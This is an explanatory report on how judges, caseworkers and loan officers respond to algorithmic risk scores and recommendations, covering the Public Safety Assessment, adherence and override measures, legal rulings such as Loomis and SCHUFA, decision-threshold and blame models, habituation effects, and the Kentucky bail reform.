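# How Judges, Caseworkers and Loan Officers Use Algorithmic Advice After Deployment

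## Risk scores, recommendations and the human who decides

Courts, welfare agencies and lenders use statistical tools to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date, harm a child or default on a loan. A risk score is such an estimate, expressed as a number or a category. A human usually makes the final decision. A judge sets bail conditions, a caseworker decides whether to open an investigation, and a loan officer approves or refuses a loan. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes this arrangement as still the norm in high-stakes decisions. The outcome therefore depends on the decision-maker as well as the tool.

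Soon after an arrest in the United States, for example, a judge holds a bail hearing and decides, often within minutes, whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. In more than 40 counties, the judge has results from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed in 2013.

### From a criminal record to a score

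The PSA's developers collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports courts using the tool, they could analyse only about half of these cases, because in the others the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact about a person raises or lowers the odds of an outcome, and simplified the results into whole points to make scoring easier. The tool uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any charge already pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. It does not use housing, employment, mental health or drug use, according to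 a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

The tool makes three separate predictions: whether the defendant will miss a court date (known as failure to appear), whether police will arrest them again, and whether any such arrest will involve violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each. In an invented example, police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year.

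- **Failure to appear.** The pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2. The total of 4, out of a possible 7, converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.
- **New arrest.** The pending charge adds 3 points, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1. The total of 5, out of 13, also converts to a 4.
- **New violent arrest.** The pending charge and the conviction add 1 point each. A "violence flag" needs 4 points, so he gets none.

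Had he been 22, his age alone would have added two points to the new-arrest total and moved that score from 4 to 5.

At the sites where researchers developed and validated the tool, 73% of people with his failure-to-appear score came to court and 68% of people with his new-arrest score were not rearrested. These figures describe groups of past defendants and don't determine what a judge should do with this one.

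### From a score to a recommendation

A recommendation is the action that an institution attaches to a score. Choosing that action is a second decision, made by different people. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, uses a grid that crosses the two six-point scales. It places the shoplifting defendant at Release Level 2 of 4, which means court reminders, a monthly check for new charges and anything else the court orders. In neighbouring Calaveras County, the Superior Court's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts the same pair of scores, and so the same prediction, at Level 1, the lowest. The City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making Matrix* puts it at Risk Level 4 of 5.

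The score at which the recommendation changes is the cut-off. In Tuolumne, one more point on the new-arrest scale would move this defendant to Level 3 and a monthly check-in with staff. Data cannot determine where the cut-off should be, because that depends on how a community weighs a missed court date or a new offence against the burden on the defendant.

The tool's sponsors dislike the word "recommendation". Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* calls the levels "presumptive", a starting point from which judges may depart when they know more about the case. For a study of behaviour the difference is slight, because the judge still sees a suggested action next to the score. Early sites used a framework that matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. Since 2018 the official guidance has replaced that framework with a grid of release conditions,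 and the same organisation's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells courts to leave detention and money bail out of the grid. Two studies of "the PSA" can therefore examine quite different advice.

Albright arranges such systems along a range with four settings. In the first, officials decide without an algorithm. In the second, they see only a score, and in the third, they see a score with a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule based on the score determines the outcome, as when a lender's website automatically refuses an application. Kentucky's judges moved from the second setting to the third in June 2011, when the state added bail recommendations to risk levels that were already available. Research that compares human decisions with what an algorithm would have chosen compares the first setting with the fourth, but most institutions fall between the two.

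### One hundred defendants

Suppose that pretrial staff recommend either release or detention for each of 100 defendants, and a judge then decides. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recommend release | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Staff recommend detention | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation, in either direction. This judge made 20 overrides, ten harsher than the recommendation and ten more lenient. The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, here (60 + 20) / 100, or 80%.

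That figure does not measure influence. A judge who never opened the staff report and released 70 of the 100 by drawing lots would still match the advice about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and an experienced judge who reads the same criminal record as the tool would match it more often than that. Nor does the rate show where the overrides fall. Split the same defendants into two groups of 50, with 35 release and 15 detention recommendations in each:

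| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge releases | 34 | 26 |
| Release recommended, judge detains | 1 | 9 |
| Detention recommended, judge releases | 9 | 1 |
| Detention recommended, judge detains | 6 | 14 |
| Adherence rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share detained | 14% | 46% |

Unequal deviation means overriding the advice more often, or in a harsher direction, for one group than for another with the same score. A judge might follow the advice equally often for Groups A and B, but use nearly every override to help someone in Group A or hurt someone in Group B. This is unequal deviation if the people compared had the same scores.

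Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, analysed 8,486 cases from a large county in the southeastern United States. Judges' decisions matched the pretrial staff's recommendations 53% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance at the same overall rates. The match rate was almost the same for white defendants (54%) and for Black, Indigenous and other defendants of colour (53%). But the published counts imply that when staff recommended release, judges detained 21% of the defendants of colour and 11% of the white defendants. Once the researchers controlled for Public Safety Assessment scores, charges, age and sex, the racial difference in overrides was no longer statistically significant. The raw gap is a reason to investigate further, but judges treating similar defendants differently by race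 is only one possible explanation.

Judges in the same county showed selective compliance, which means systematically following advice in some kinds of case and overriding it in others. They followed 81% of recommendations to release but only 45% of recommendations to detain. Staff had advised detention for 78% of defendants, and the judges detained 39%.

Any such table also describes only the period it covers. Drift is a change over time in how much, or in what way, people use the same advice. Adherence in the invented court might fall from 80% to 65% as the judge loses interest in the tool. It might also stay at 80% while the judge's overrides shift from lenient to harsh, and a court that monitored only the overall rate would miss that change.

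### The outcomes nobody sees

It is harder to tell whether the 20 overrides were good decisions. A judge may override because of private information, meaning facts that the judge can see and the algorithm cannot. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, write the tool's prediction as *f(X)*, a function of recorded facts. They write the judge's as *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* stands for informative facts missing from the record, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* for noise, such as the judge's fatigue. An override that comes from *U* may improve on the tool's prediction and one that comes from *ε* probably will not, but the table does not distinguish between them.

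Most of the outcomes needed to tell them apart are missing. Suppose that 6 of the 60 defendants whom the judge released as advised are arrested again, as are 3 of the 10 released against advice. We can't know how many of the 30 in jail would have been arrested if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes we can observe.

The judge detained ten defendants whom staff had recommended releasing. If they resembled the 60 who went home, about one of them would have been arrested again, and the judge jailed the other nine unnecessarily. If the judge had noticed a real sign of risk, seven or eight might have been arrested again. The table is compatible with any number from zero to ten. The lenient overrides are little better as a guide, since the judge chose those ten defendants from a group of 30, presumably because they seemed safer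 than the rest. If the judge had released all 30, there could have been anywhere from 3 to 23 new arrests.

Bechtel and colleagues faced the same limit, as they could examine outcomes only for the 1,575 people whom judges had released and whose cases had closed. Among them, 17% of defendants released against the recommendation were arrested again, compared with 7% of those released in line with it. Everyone in the first group had been recommended for detention, usually with higher scores, so the difference alone does not show that the judges decided badly. After adjustment for scores and other characteristics, adherence had no significant association with any of the three outcomes. The same limit affects the PSA itself, because its developers had to leave out many detained defendants.

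### The last word in law

Legal rules in the United States and Europe assume that a person can consider a score without being governed by it. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, is an early and much-cited statement of this assumption. Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker does not disclose how it weighs its factors, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process.

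The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it cannot be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. The court expected people to disagree with the tool, and cited a forecast by the state's corrections department that staff would do so in about 10% of cases. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack summarized the rule as allowing judges to "consider" the score but not to "rely" on it.

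It is hard to know which of the two a judge has done. In Loomis's case, the court gave weight to the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, but a judge's account of a single case is weak evidence for such a counterfactual claim.

European law more openly makes the answer depend on how lenders behave. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, a woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. The court held that producing the score is already such a decision if the lender "draws strongly"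 on it. The law prohibits such decisions in principle unless a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Safeguards must then apply, including a right to human intervention. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, observed that the result rested on a factual finding by the referring German court that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. A lender's adherence rate can therefore help to settle whether the score or the loan officer made the decision.

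Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use and disregard their output, though critics doubt that people can do this reliably. Systems that assess loan applications count as high-risk (Euronews, 2025). The article does not yet apply to them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems of this kind (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products (Pinsent Masons).

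### Accuracy and effect

Early debate about these tools was mostly about how well they predict. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. They treat whether a tool predicts better than judges and what happens when judges receive its advice as two further, separate questions. A tool can predict better than judges and still change little if they routinely disregard it.

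The 100 defendants show why. The staff recommended detaining 30 people and the judge detained 30, but ten of those detained were not people the staff had recommended detaining. The tool's AUC would be the same whether the judge followed every recommendation or none. To learn what effect the advice had, researchers need to know what the judge would have decided without it. They have tried to find this out by studying policy changes, by comparing judges who see similar cases and, in Wisconsin, by running a trial that decided at random which judges' files would include the PSA. In each case, they want to know what officials do differently because of the advice, and whether those changes make the decisions better.

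## Models of why people follow or override advice

Two judges can follow the same recommendation to release a defendant for different reasons. One has read the file and agrees. The other has doubts but expects less trouble if the defendant offends after a release that the court's guidelines supported. Both decisions count equally toward the adherence rate, but a better prediction might change the first judge's decisions and have little effect on the second's.

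### The release threshold

Models of these decisions usually compare expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant misses court or offends if released, *m* the cost to the judge of such a visible failure, and *d* the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge releases when

*p* × *m* < *d*, or equivalently *p* < *d*/*m*.

With *d* = 2 and *m* = 10, the threshold is 0.20, so the judge releases anyone whose risk seems lower than one in five.

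This simplifies Albright's model of bail, in which the judge's losses are purely reputational. The judge chooses between lenient bail, which requires no money, and harsh bail, which some defendants can pay. If a defendant pays and then offends, the judge loses no reputation, because the offense shows that harsh bail was justified. If half of the defendants can pay, harsh bail has an expected loss of 1 instead of 2, and the threshold for lenient bail falls to 0.10.

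An institution's cut-off is also a threshold. A judge may override a recommendation because he or she estimates the probability *p* differently or weighs the costs *m* and *d* differently. The recommendation itself may also change those costs.

### Private information and misread scores

In the most favourable account of overrides, the judge has information about *p* that the tool lacks. A score might put a defendant's risk at 0.25, above the threshold, but the judge hears that his sister will drive him to court and revises the estimate to 0.15. Another defendant's alarming answers might lead the judge to raise the estimate. If private information explains overrides, judges should override in both directions, based on facts missing from the score. Defendants released against advice should also do better than their scores predicted, though selective labels make that hard to check.

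Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one test based on judges' decisions. Researchers identified judges who outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, then collected extra facts from case reports, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses and aggravating circumstances. With these facts, a statistical model predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the other judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges were apparently using the additional information consistently.

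If people hold such information, the best advice for them may differ from the best automatic decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with an online task in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, and they randomly varied the algorithm that produced the recommendations. The most successful algorithm assumed selective compliance, meaning that people follow advice only where they are unsure. Participants who received its advice did better than unassisted participants and better than any of the algorithms alone. This is unusual, as they cite a review of 53 articles comparing people, algorithms and people with algorithms, in which the combination came first in only 16.

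The human may also get *p* wrong by misreading the score. Albright points out that a label such as "moderate risk" ranks a defendant above the low-risk group without giving a probability. Judges can also misread a number. The shoplifting defendant described earlier scored 4 out of 6 for new arrest, and 32% of people with that score were rearrested. A judge who takes "4 out of 6" to mean two chances in three puts the risk at about double that rate, and with a threshold of 0.50 would jail someone they would have released had they read the score correctly. In court records, this mistake looks the same as a harsher attitude to crime. Printing the percentage beside the score could help tell them apart, because it should reduce misreading but not harshness.

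### Other goals

A judge can read the score correctly, have no extra information and still override the recommendation because they have a goal the institution didn't build into it. Age is the standard example, because risk tools add points for youth, while sentencing judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges resisted harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. If a judge rates the harm of jailing a 19-year-old as 4 instead of 2, the formula gives a threshold of 0.40 for that defendant.

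Overrides of this kind should follow characteristics the tool already counts and go in the same direction each time. They need not improve predictions, because the judge isn't trying to predict better. Less defensible preferences take the same mathematical form. Stevenson and Doleac also found that race predicted departures from the advice, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read this as possible bias against an out-group.

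Pay can also shape people's goals. Suppose a loan officer earns a commission on every loan, while the bank bears the losses from defaults, which come years later. The officer loses a commission by refusing an applicant but loses little if a loan goes bad, so overrides should favour approval, especially when a sales target is close.

In the county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, lenient overrides outnumbered harsh ones by about ten to one. Private information alone would probably not produce that pattern unless nearly everything judges learned in court was reassuring. The pattern is easier to explain if judges had a higher threshold than the people who designed the recommendations.

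### Blame

In the explanations so far, the recommendation is only a source of information. It might also change the penalty a judge faces for a mistake. If a judge releases someone on advice and the release goes badly, part of the blame may fall on whoever designed the recommendation. Suppose a "release" recommendation cuts the penalty *m* from 10 to 7. The threshold rises from 2/10 = 0.20 to 2/7, or about 0.29. The judge now releases a defendant with a risk of 0.25, although the judge's belief about that defendant has not changed.

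Albright compares this theory with the conventional one, in which recommendations matter only because they convey predictions. She can test the two in Kentucky because judges there had access to risk levels before the state added recommendations. Under the conventional theory, a judge who already knows a defendant is "moderate risk" learns nothing from a recommendation that follows automatically from that level, so decisions should stay the same. Under the blame theory, lenient bail should become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stay unchanged for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Albright's estimate that lenient decisions rose by 30–40% in marginal cases favours the blame theory.

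Albright's model lowers the penalty for an error made while following advice, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 model raises the penalty for an error made against it. If releasing someone against a "detain" recommendation raises *m* from 10 to 15, the threshold falls to 2/15, or about 0.13. The lower penalty makes judges more lenient when the advice is lenient, while the higher penalty makes them harsher when the advice is harsh. Data from a court that issues only "release" recommendations would reveal the first effect but not the second, because no one there could be released against advice.

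Their formula also counts detention as an error only if the defendant would have behaved well. Write *a* for the cost of jailing such a person and *b* for the cost of releasing someone who fails. Without advice, the judge releases when *p* is no higher than

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

With a surcharge *s* for a failed release against advice, the limit becomes

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *s*).

For *a* = 2, *b* = 10 and *s* = 5, the risk threshold for detention drops from 0.17 to 0.12. The recommendation may also provide information about risk, which changes *p* itself. But a judge who has considered that information and still puts the risk at 0.15 will detain a defendant whom they would have released under the higher threshold.

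McLaughlin and Spiess prove that judges follow advice more often when the penalty for overriding it is larger. If the judge and the institution share the same goals, a larger penalty also makes decisions worse on average, because judges stop acting on what they know. In some settings, decisions are worse than they would be with no advice. The harm is greatest in uncertain cases and absent when the judge is sure of the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose that the algorithm answer "don't know" in borderline cases, so that judges can use their private information without having to override a recommendation. If the judge's goals differ from the institution's, however, a larger penalty may bring decisions closer to what the institution wants.

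The extra penalty could come from audits and public criticism, or from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, with the recommended action as the point of comparison. Public criticism is likely to fall only on mistaken releases, because the public cannot see mistaken detentions. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. In New York, judges have told courtrooms that the law forced them to release people.

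Experiments on how onlookers assign blame partly support the idea that people are penalized for overriding advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people how reasonable a doctor had been in a case where a chemotherapy dose harmed a cancer patient. When the AI system had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated a doctor who accepted the advice at 5.45 out of 7 and one who rejected it at 4.74. German doctors and German laypeople also rated rejection lower. When the system had recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor accepted the advice made no meaningful difference to the ratings. The penalty for an override may therefore depend on whether the advice matches normal practice.

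*The Algorithm Let Them Do It, the Algorithm Helped Them Do It*, an MIT study, found that participants held a biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. A human adviser reduced perceived responsibility by a similar amount. The scenarios covered courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Neither experiment measured what officials expect to happen to them, although the threshold in the model depends on that expectation.

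Factors other than blame can also shift the threshold at which people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran a web experiment with 290 people that compared a system giving recommendations with one organised around hypotheses for the user to weigh. Overall performance was identical, but recommendations lowered the amount of evidence participants needed before deciding and changed the mix of their errors, for experts as much as for novices. These participants did not face elections or public anger, so a shifted threshold does not prove that blame caused it.

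### The cost of checking

People may follow advice because checking it takes effort. Suppose a recommendation is wrong in 10% of cases, a wrong decision means a loss of 10 units for the caseworker, and reading the whole file always reveals the error. Reading then saves 1 unit per case on average, and the caseworker will do it only if the time and trouble amount to less than that. If the tool improves and errs in only 2% of cases, reading saves just 0.2 units. A more accurate tool can therefore lead to less checking and make any error that remains more likely to get through.

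If people follow advice to avoid reviewing the case themselves, they should follow it more often when caseloads are higher and less often when the evidence is easier to inspect. They should also be as likely to follow bad advice as good, because they can't tell the two apart without opening the file. Someone with private information about the case would follow good advice more often than bad.

Overriding advice can also take effort, as when a caseworker has to fill in a form or get a supervisor's approval. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as an extension of their blame model. Blame matters only if the override turns out badly, so it doesn't deter a judge who is certain the advice is wrong, but a form takes the same time whether the judge is right or wrong. In the simple formula with *d* = 2 and *m* = 10, if paperwork adds a burden of 1 to each override, the judge will release against advice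 only if *p* is below 0.10. If it adds 2, the judge will never release against advice, even when the defendant poses no risk.

### How repeated use changes the effect

All of these forces can change as people gain experience with a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate a first encounter from long use. The following example uses invented numbers for the quality of decisions made in month six by four randomly formed groups of caseworkers.

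| Access to the tool | Correct decisions per 100 in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 70 |
| For the first time in month six | 76 |
| From the start, including month six | 70 |
| From the start, but removed in month six | 66 |

The *immediate effect* compares first-time users with people who have never had the tool: 76 − 70 = +6. The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with first-time users: 70 − 76 = −6. The *global effect* compares long-term users with people who have never had the tool: 70 − 70 = 0. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the first-time users' result appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

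(70 − 70) = (76 − 70) + (70 − 76).

The *skilling effect* is the performance of people who have just lost the tool minus that of people who never had it, here 66 − 70 = −4. A negative value means that the people who had the tool have become worse at doing the job unaided.

A one-day trial of this tool would show a gain of six correct decisions per 100. A trial that compared only the long-term users with the group that never had the tool would show no effect, and the agency might scrap a tool that refresher training could make useful again. The reverse can also happen when a tool confuses people at first but helps them once they learn its weaknesses.

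The same arithmetic shows that drift can have more than one cause. If first-time users in month one had gained 10 correct decisions per 100, the tool's total effect would have fallen by 10 by month six. Habituation would account for 6 of those. The other 4 would come from the drop in the immediate effect from 10 to 6, which must have another cause, such as a different mix of cases or caseworkers who have improved on their own.

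Researchers rarely collect the data needed to make these distinctions. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. At least some participants in every trial used the algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or lasted after the algorithm was removed. Three-quarters took place in laboratories or used invented cases, and the median number of decisions per participant was 28, which a busy bail judge could reach in a day.

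### Three shapes of habituation

Wang and Baiocchi model three ways behaviour might change. Under *automation bias*, people agree with the tool more often the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. Under *alert fatigue*, each piece of bad advice makes them less willing to follow the next. Under *calibrated reliance*, they gradually learn to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Change is fastest at the start and then levels off. If each assisted decision closes a tenth of the remaining gap, half of the shift towards automation bias has happened after about seven decisions.

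The table applies their equations to a hypothetical tool that is right 80% of the time. Unaided staff would choose the recommended action in 60% of cases, and seeing the advice for the first time raises this to 70%.

| | Match when advice is right | Match when advice is wrong | Adherence rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 60% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| First use | 70% | 70% | 70% | 62% |
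| Long use, automation bias | 90% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Long use, alert fatigue | 60% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Long use, calibrated reliance | 90% | 50% | 82% | 82% |

Adherence rises under both automation bias and calibrated reliance, so an agency cannot tell complacency from learning by the adherence rate alone. It would also need to know how often staff followed wrong advice.

Automation bias also improves decisions in this example, because the tool is better than the staff and they are assumed to be no more likely to agree with it when it is right than when it is wrong. It harms the decisions of people who start out able to spot the tool's mistakes, and the harm depends on how much private information it displaces. If the calibrated staff in the last row increased their adherence from 82% to 95%, for good and bad advice alike, their correct decisions would fall from 82% to 77%.

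In Wang and Baiocchi's model, alert fatigue sets in only if people discover that the advice was wrong before they make their next decision. Few judges or loan officers get feedback that fast. If judges lose trust only through failures they can see, they should lose trust in "release" recommendations sooner than in "detain" recommendations, because they can't see what a detained defendant would have done if released.

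Whether a trial can detect these effects depends on its design. Many trials randomise case by case, so each person decides some cases with advice and others without, and gets less exposure to the advice than they would after full deployment. In the automation-bias example, a long trial that gave advice in half of the cases would find a gain of 12 percentage points, whereas permanent use would bring 18. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some staff the tool throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at staggered dates. This allows researchers to estimate all four effects, but it needs many participants, and few courts have enough judges. In their simulations of automation bias, this design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when habituation was strong, and at least 833 when it was half as strong.

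## Courts before and after a policy change

When a court adopts a risk tool, or attaches recommendations to scores it already has, researchers can compare decisions before and after the change. But other things may change at the same time. Police might start arresting different people, or judges might already be growing more lenient. Most studies deal with this in one of two ways.

### Difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity

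*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in cases a policy affected with the change in cases it didn't. Suppose a state starts recommending release without money bail for low-risk defendants and makes no recommendation for high-risk ones. Over the next year, the share released without money bail rises from 30% to 50% in the low-risk group and from 15% to 20% in the high-risk group. The 5-point rise among high-risk defendants is an estimate of the effect of everything else that changed that year, so the policy's estimated effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in the months before the policy began.

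*Regression discontinuity* compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A defendant with 13 points and a defendant with 14 have almost the same predicted risk, but if the recommendation stops at 13, only the first gets it. A sudden jump in judges' decisions between those two scores is probably an effect of the recommendation. The comparison fails if something else also changes at that score, or if the person filling in the form adjusts the total to put a sympathetic defendant on the favourable side. It also applies only to people near the cut-off, so it does not show how the advice affected someone with 2 points. In a variant, researchers treat the date of a policy change as the cut-off and compare cases decided just before and just after it.

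### Kentucky's default

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade in which the state's jail and prison population had grown substantially. Before the law, a pretrial officer already telephoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's booking, described the person and the alleged offence, and might mention a risk level of low, moderate or high. The judge decided in a few minutes. The law required the officer to give the risk level and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who departed from this default had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

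This default was far more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money in only 32% of all cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching what judges were already doing would have covered scores below 4, rather than the scores below 14 that the legislature chose.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points, from 63% to 100%, if judges had always followed the law's default of release without money bail. It rose by only 4 points, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of these defendants, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70% and others to almost none.

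Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the law found a larger initial change in bail conditions. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The 13-point figure counts only people released without posting bail, and many defendants with money bail pay it and go home. It is therefore compatible with the 4-point figure if most of the people who benefited from the default would have raised the money anyway.

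The later decline has more than one possible cause. Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That would have left judges with a more serious set of cases, so the raw release rate could have fallen even if they treated each defendant exactly as before. Kentucky also changed its risk tool at the end of June 2013, so by 2016 judges were no longer responding to quite the same advice. Judges may plausibly have returned to old habits, but these figures don't separate that effect from the other two.

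### The effect of the recommendation alone

Under the law, judges heard a recommendation during the telephone call for the first time, and some of them probably heard the risk level for the first time too. Albright tried to separate the effects of these two changes. She used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring rules stayed fixed, and dropped the offences for which police were supposed to switch to citations.

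Albright used high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the comparison group. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, meaning release without money, an increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Before the law, lenient bail rates in the two groups had moved in parallel, although Albright could check this for less than three months because Kentucky had changed its scoring rules that March.

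Even so, judges still refused lenient bail to more than half of the people recommended for it.

For defendants near the cut-off, Albright compared the jump in lenient bail between scores of 14 and 13 before and after the law.

| | Extra lenient bail just below the high-risk cut-off |
|---|---|
| After the law | 12.7 points |
| Before the law | 6.5 points |
| Difference | 6.2 points |

A jump already existed before the recommendation was introduced, for two reasons. Judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction rises from around 40% to 60% at that score. Both reasons applied equally after the law, so subtracting the earlier jump should leave the effect of the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

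That calculation assumes that judges heard the risk levels as often before the law as after it. To check, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was about 8 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges reacted to the label the same way whenever they heard it, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law.

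Albright estimates the recommendation's effect in marginal cases at 30–40%. The range depends on what caused the 6.5-point jump at the high-risk cut-off before the law. If the label caused all of it, the jump at full use instead of 80% would have been 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points. The law's requirement to mention the label would then account for 1.6 of the 6.2 points, leaving 4.6 for the recommendation, or about 30% of the 16% baseline. If prior felony convictions caused the entire earlier jump, the recommendation accounts for the full 6.2 points, or about 40%. The 80% figure is uncertain because the 2-point difference behind it was not statistically significant.

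Her simplest check avoids the problem. She looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, meaning no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions. A judge would hardly need a label to see that they were low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 points.

These results fit Albright's blame theory. But Kentucky's recommendation was also a default set by statute, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Some judges may have followed it because they thought the law required them to, which would have produced the same rise in lenient bail.

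### Race and county in Kentucky

In another version of the paper, Albright reports that some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. The gap can widen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

A reform can open a racial gap in lenient bail even if no judge treats white and Black defendants differently. In a hypothetical example, two counties each have 1,000 eligible defendants, all with the same score. The first county has 800 white and 200 Black defendants, and the second has the reverse. Before the reform, judges in both counties grant lenient bail to 30% of defendants of each race. Afterward, judges in the first county grant it to 50% of each race, while judges in the second ignore the new default and stay at 30%. Across the two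 counties, the rate rises to 46% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants, a gap of 12 points.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, reviewed Stevenson's Kentucky study and a 2019 paper by Albright. They attributed the growth in racial disparities largely to regional differences in whether judges followed the default. Black defendants still gained less from the reform than white defendants with the same score, but reviewing individual judges for racial bias would miss a gap that arises because judges across whole counties disregard the default.

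### Virginia's ticked box

Virginia used a risk tool to make recommendations about sentencing. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and from July 2002 courts statewide used the tool to identify them. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

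A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for the offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. If the total fell below the cut-off, they ticked the box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative was probation or another sentence without jail, though for someone facing prison it could also be a shorter term in jail. Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but they could ignore the recommendation without explaining why because it only widened the range of sentences that complied.

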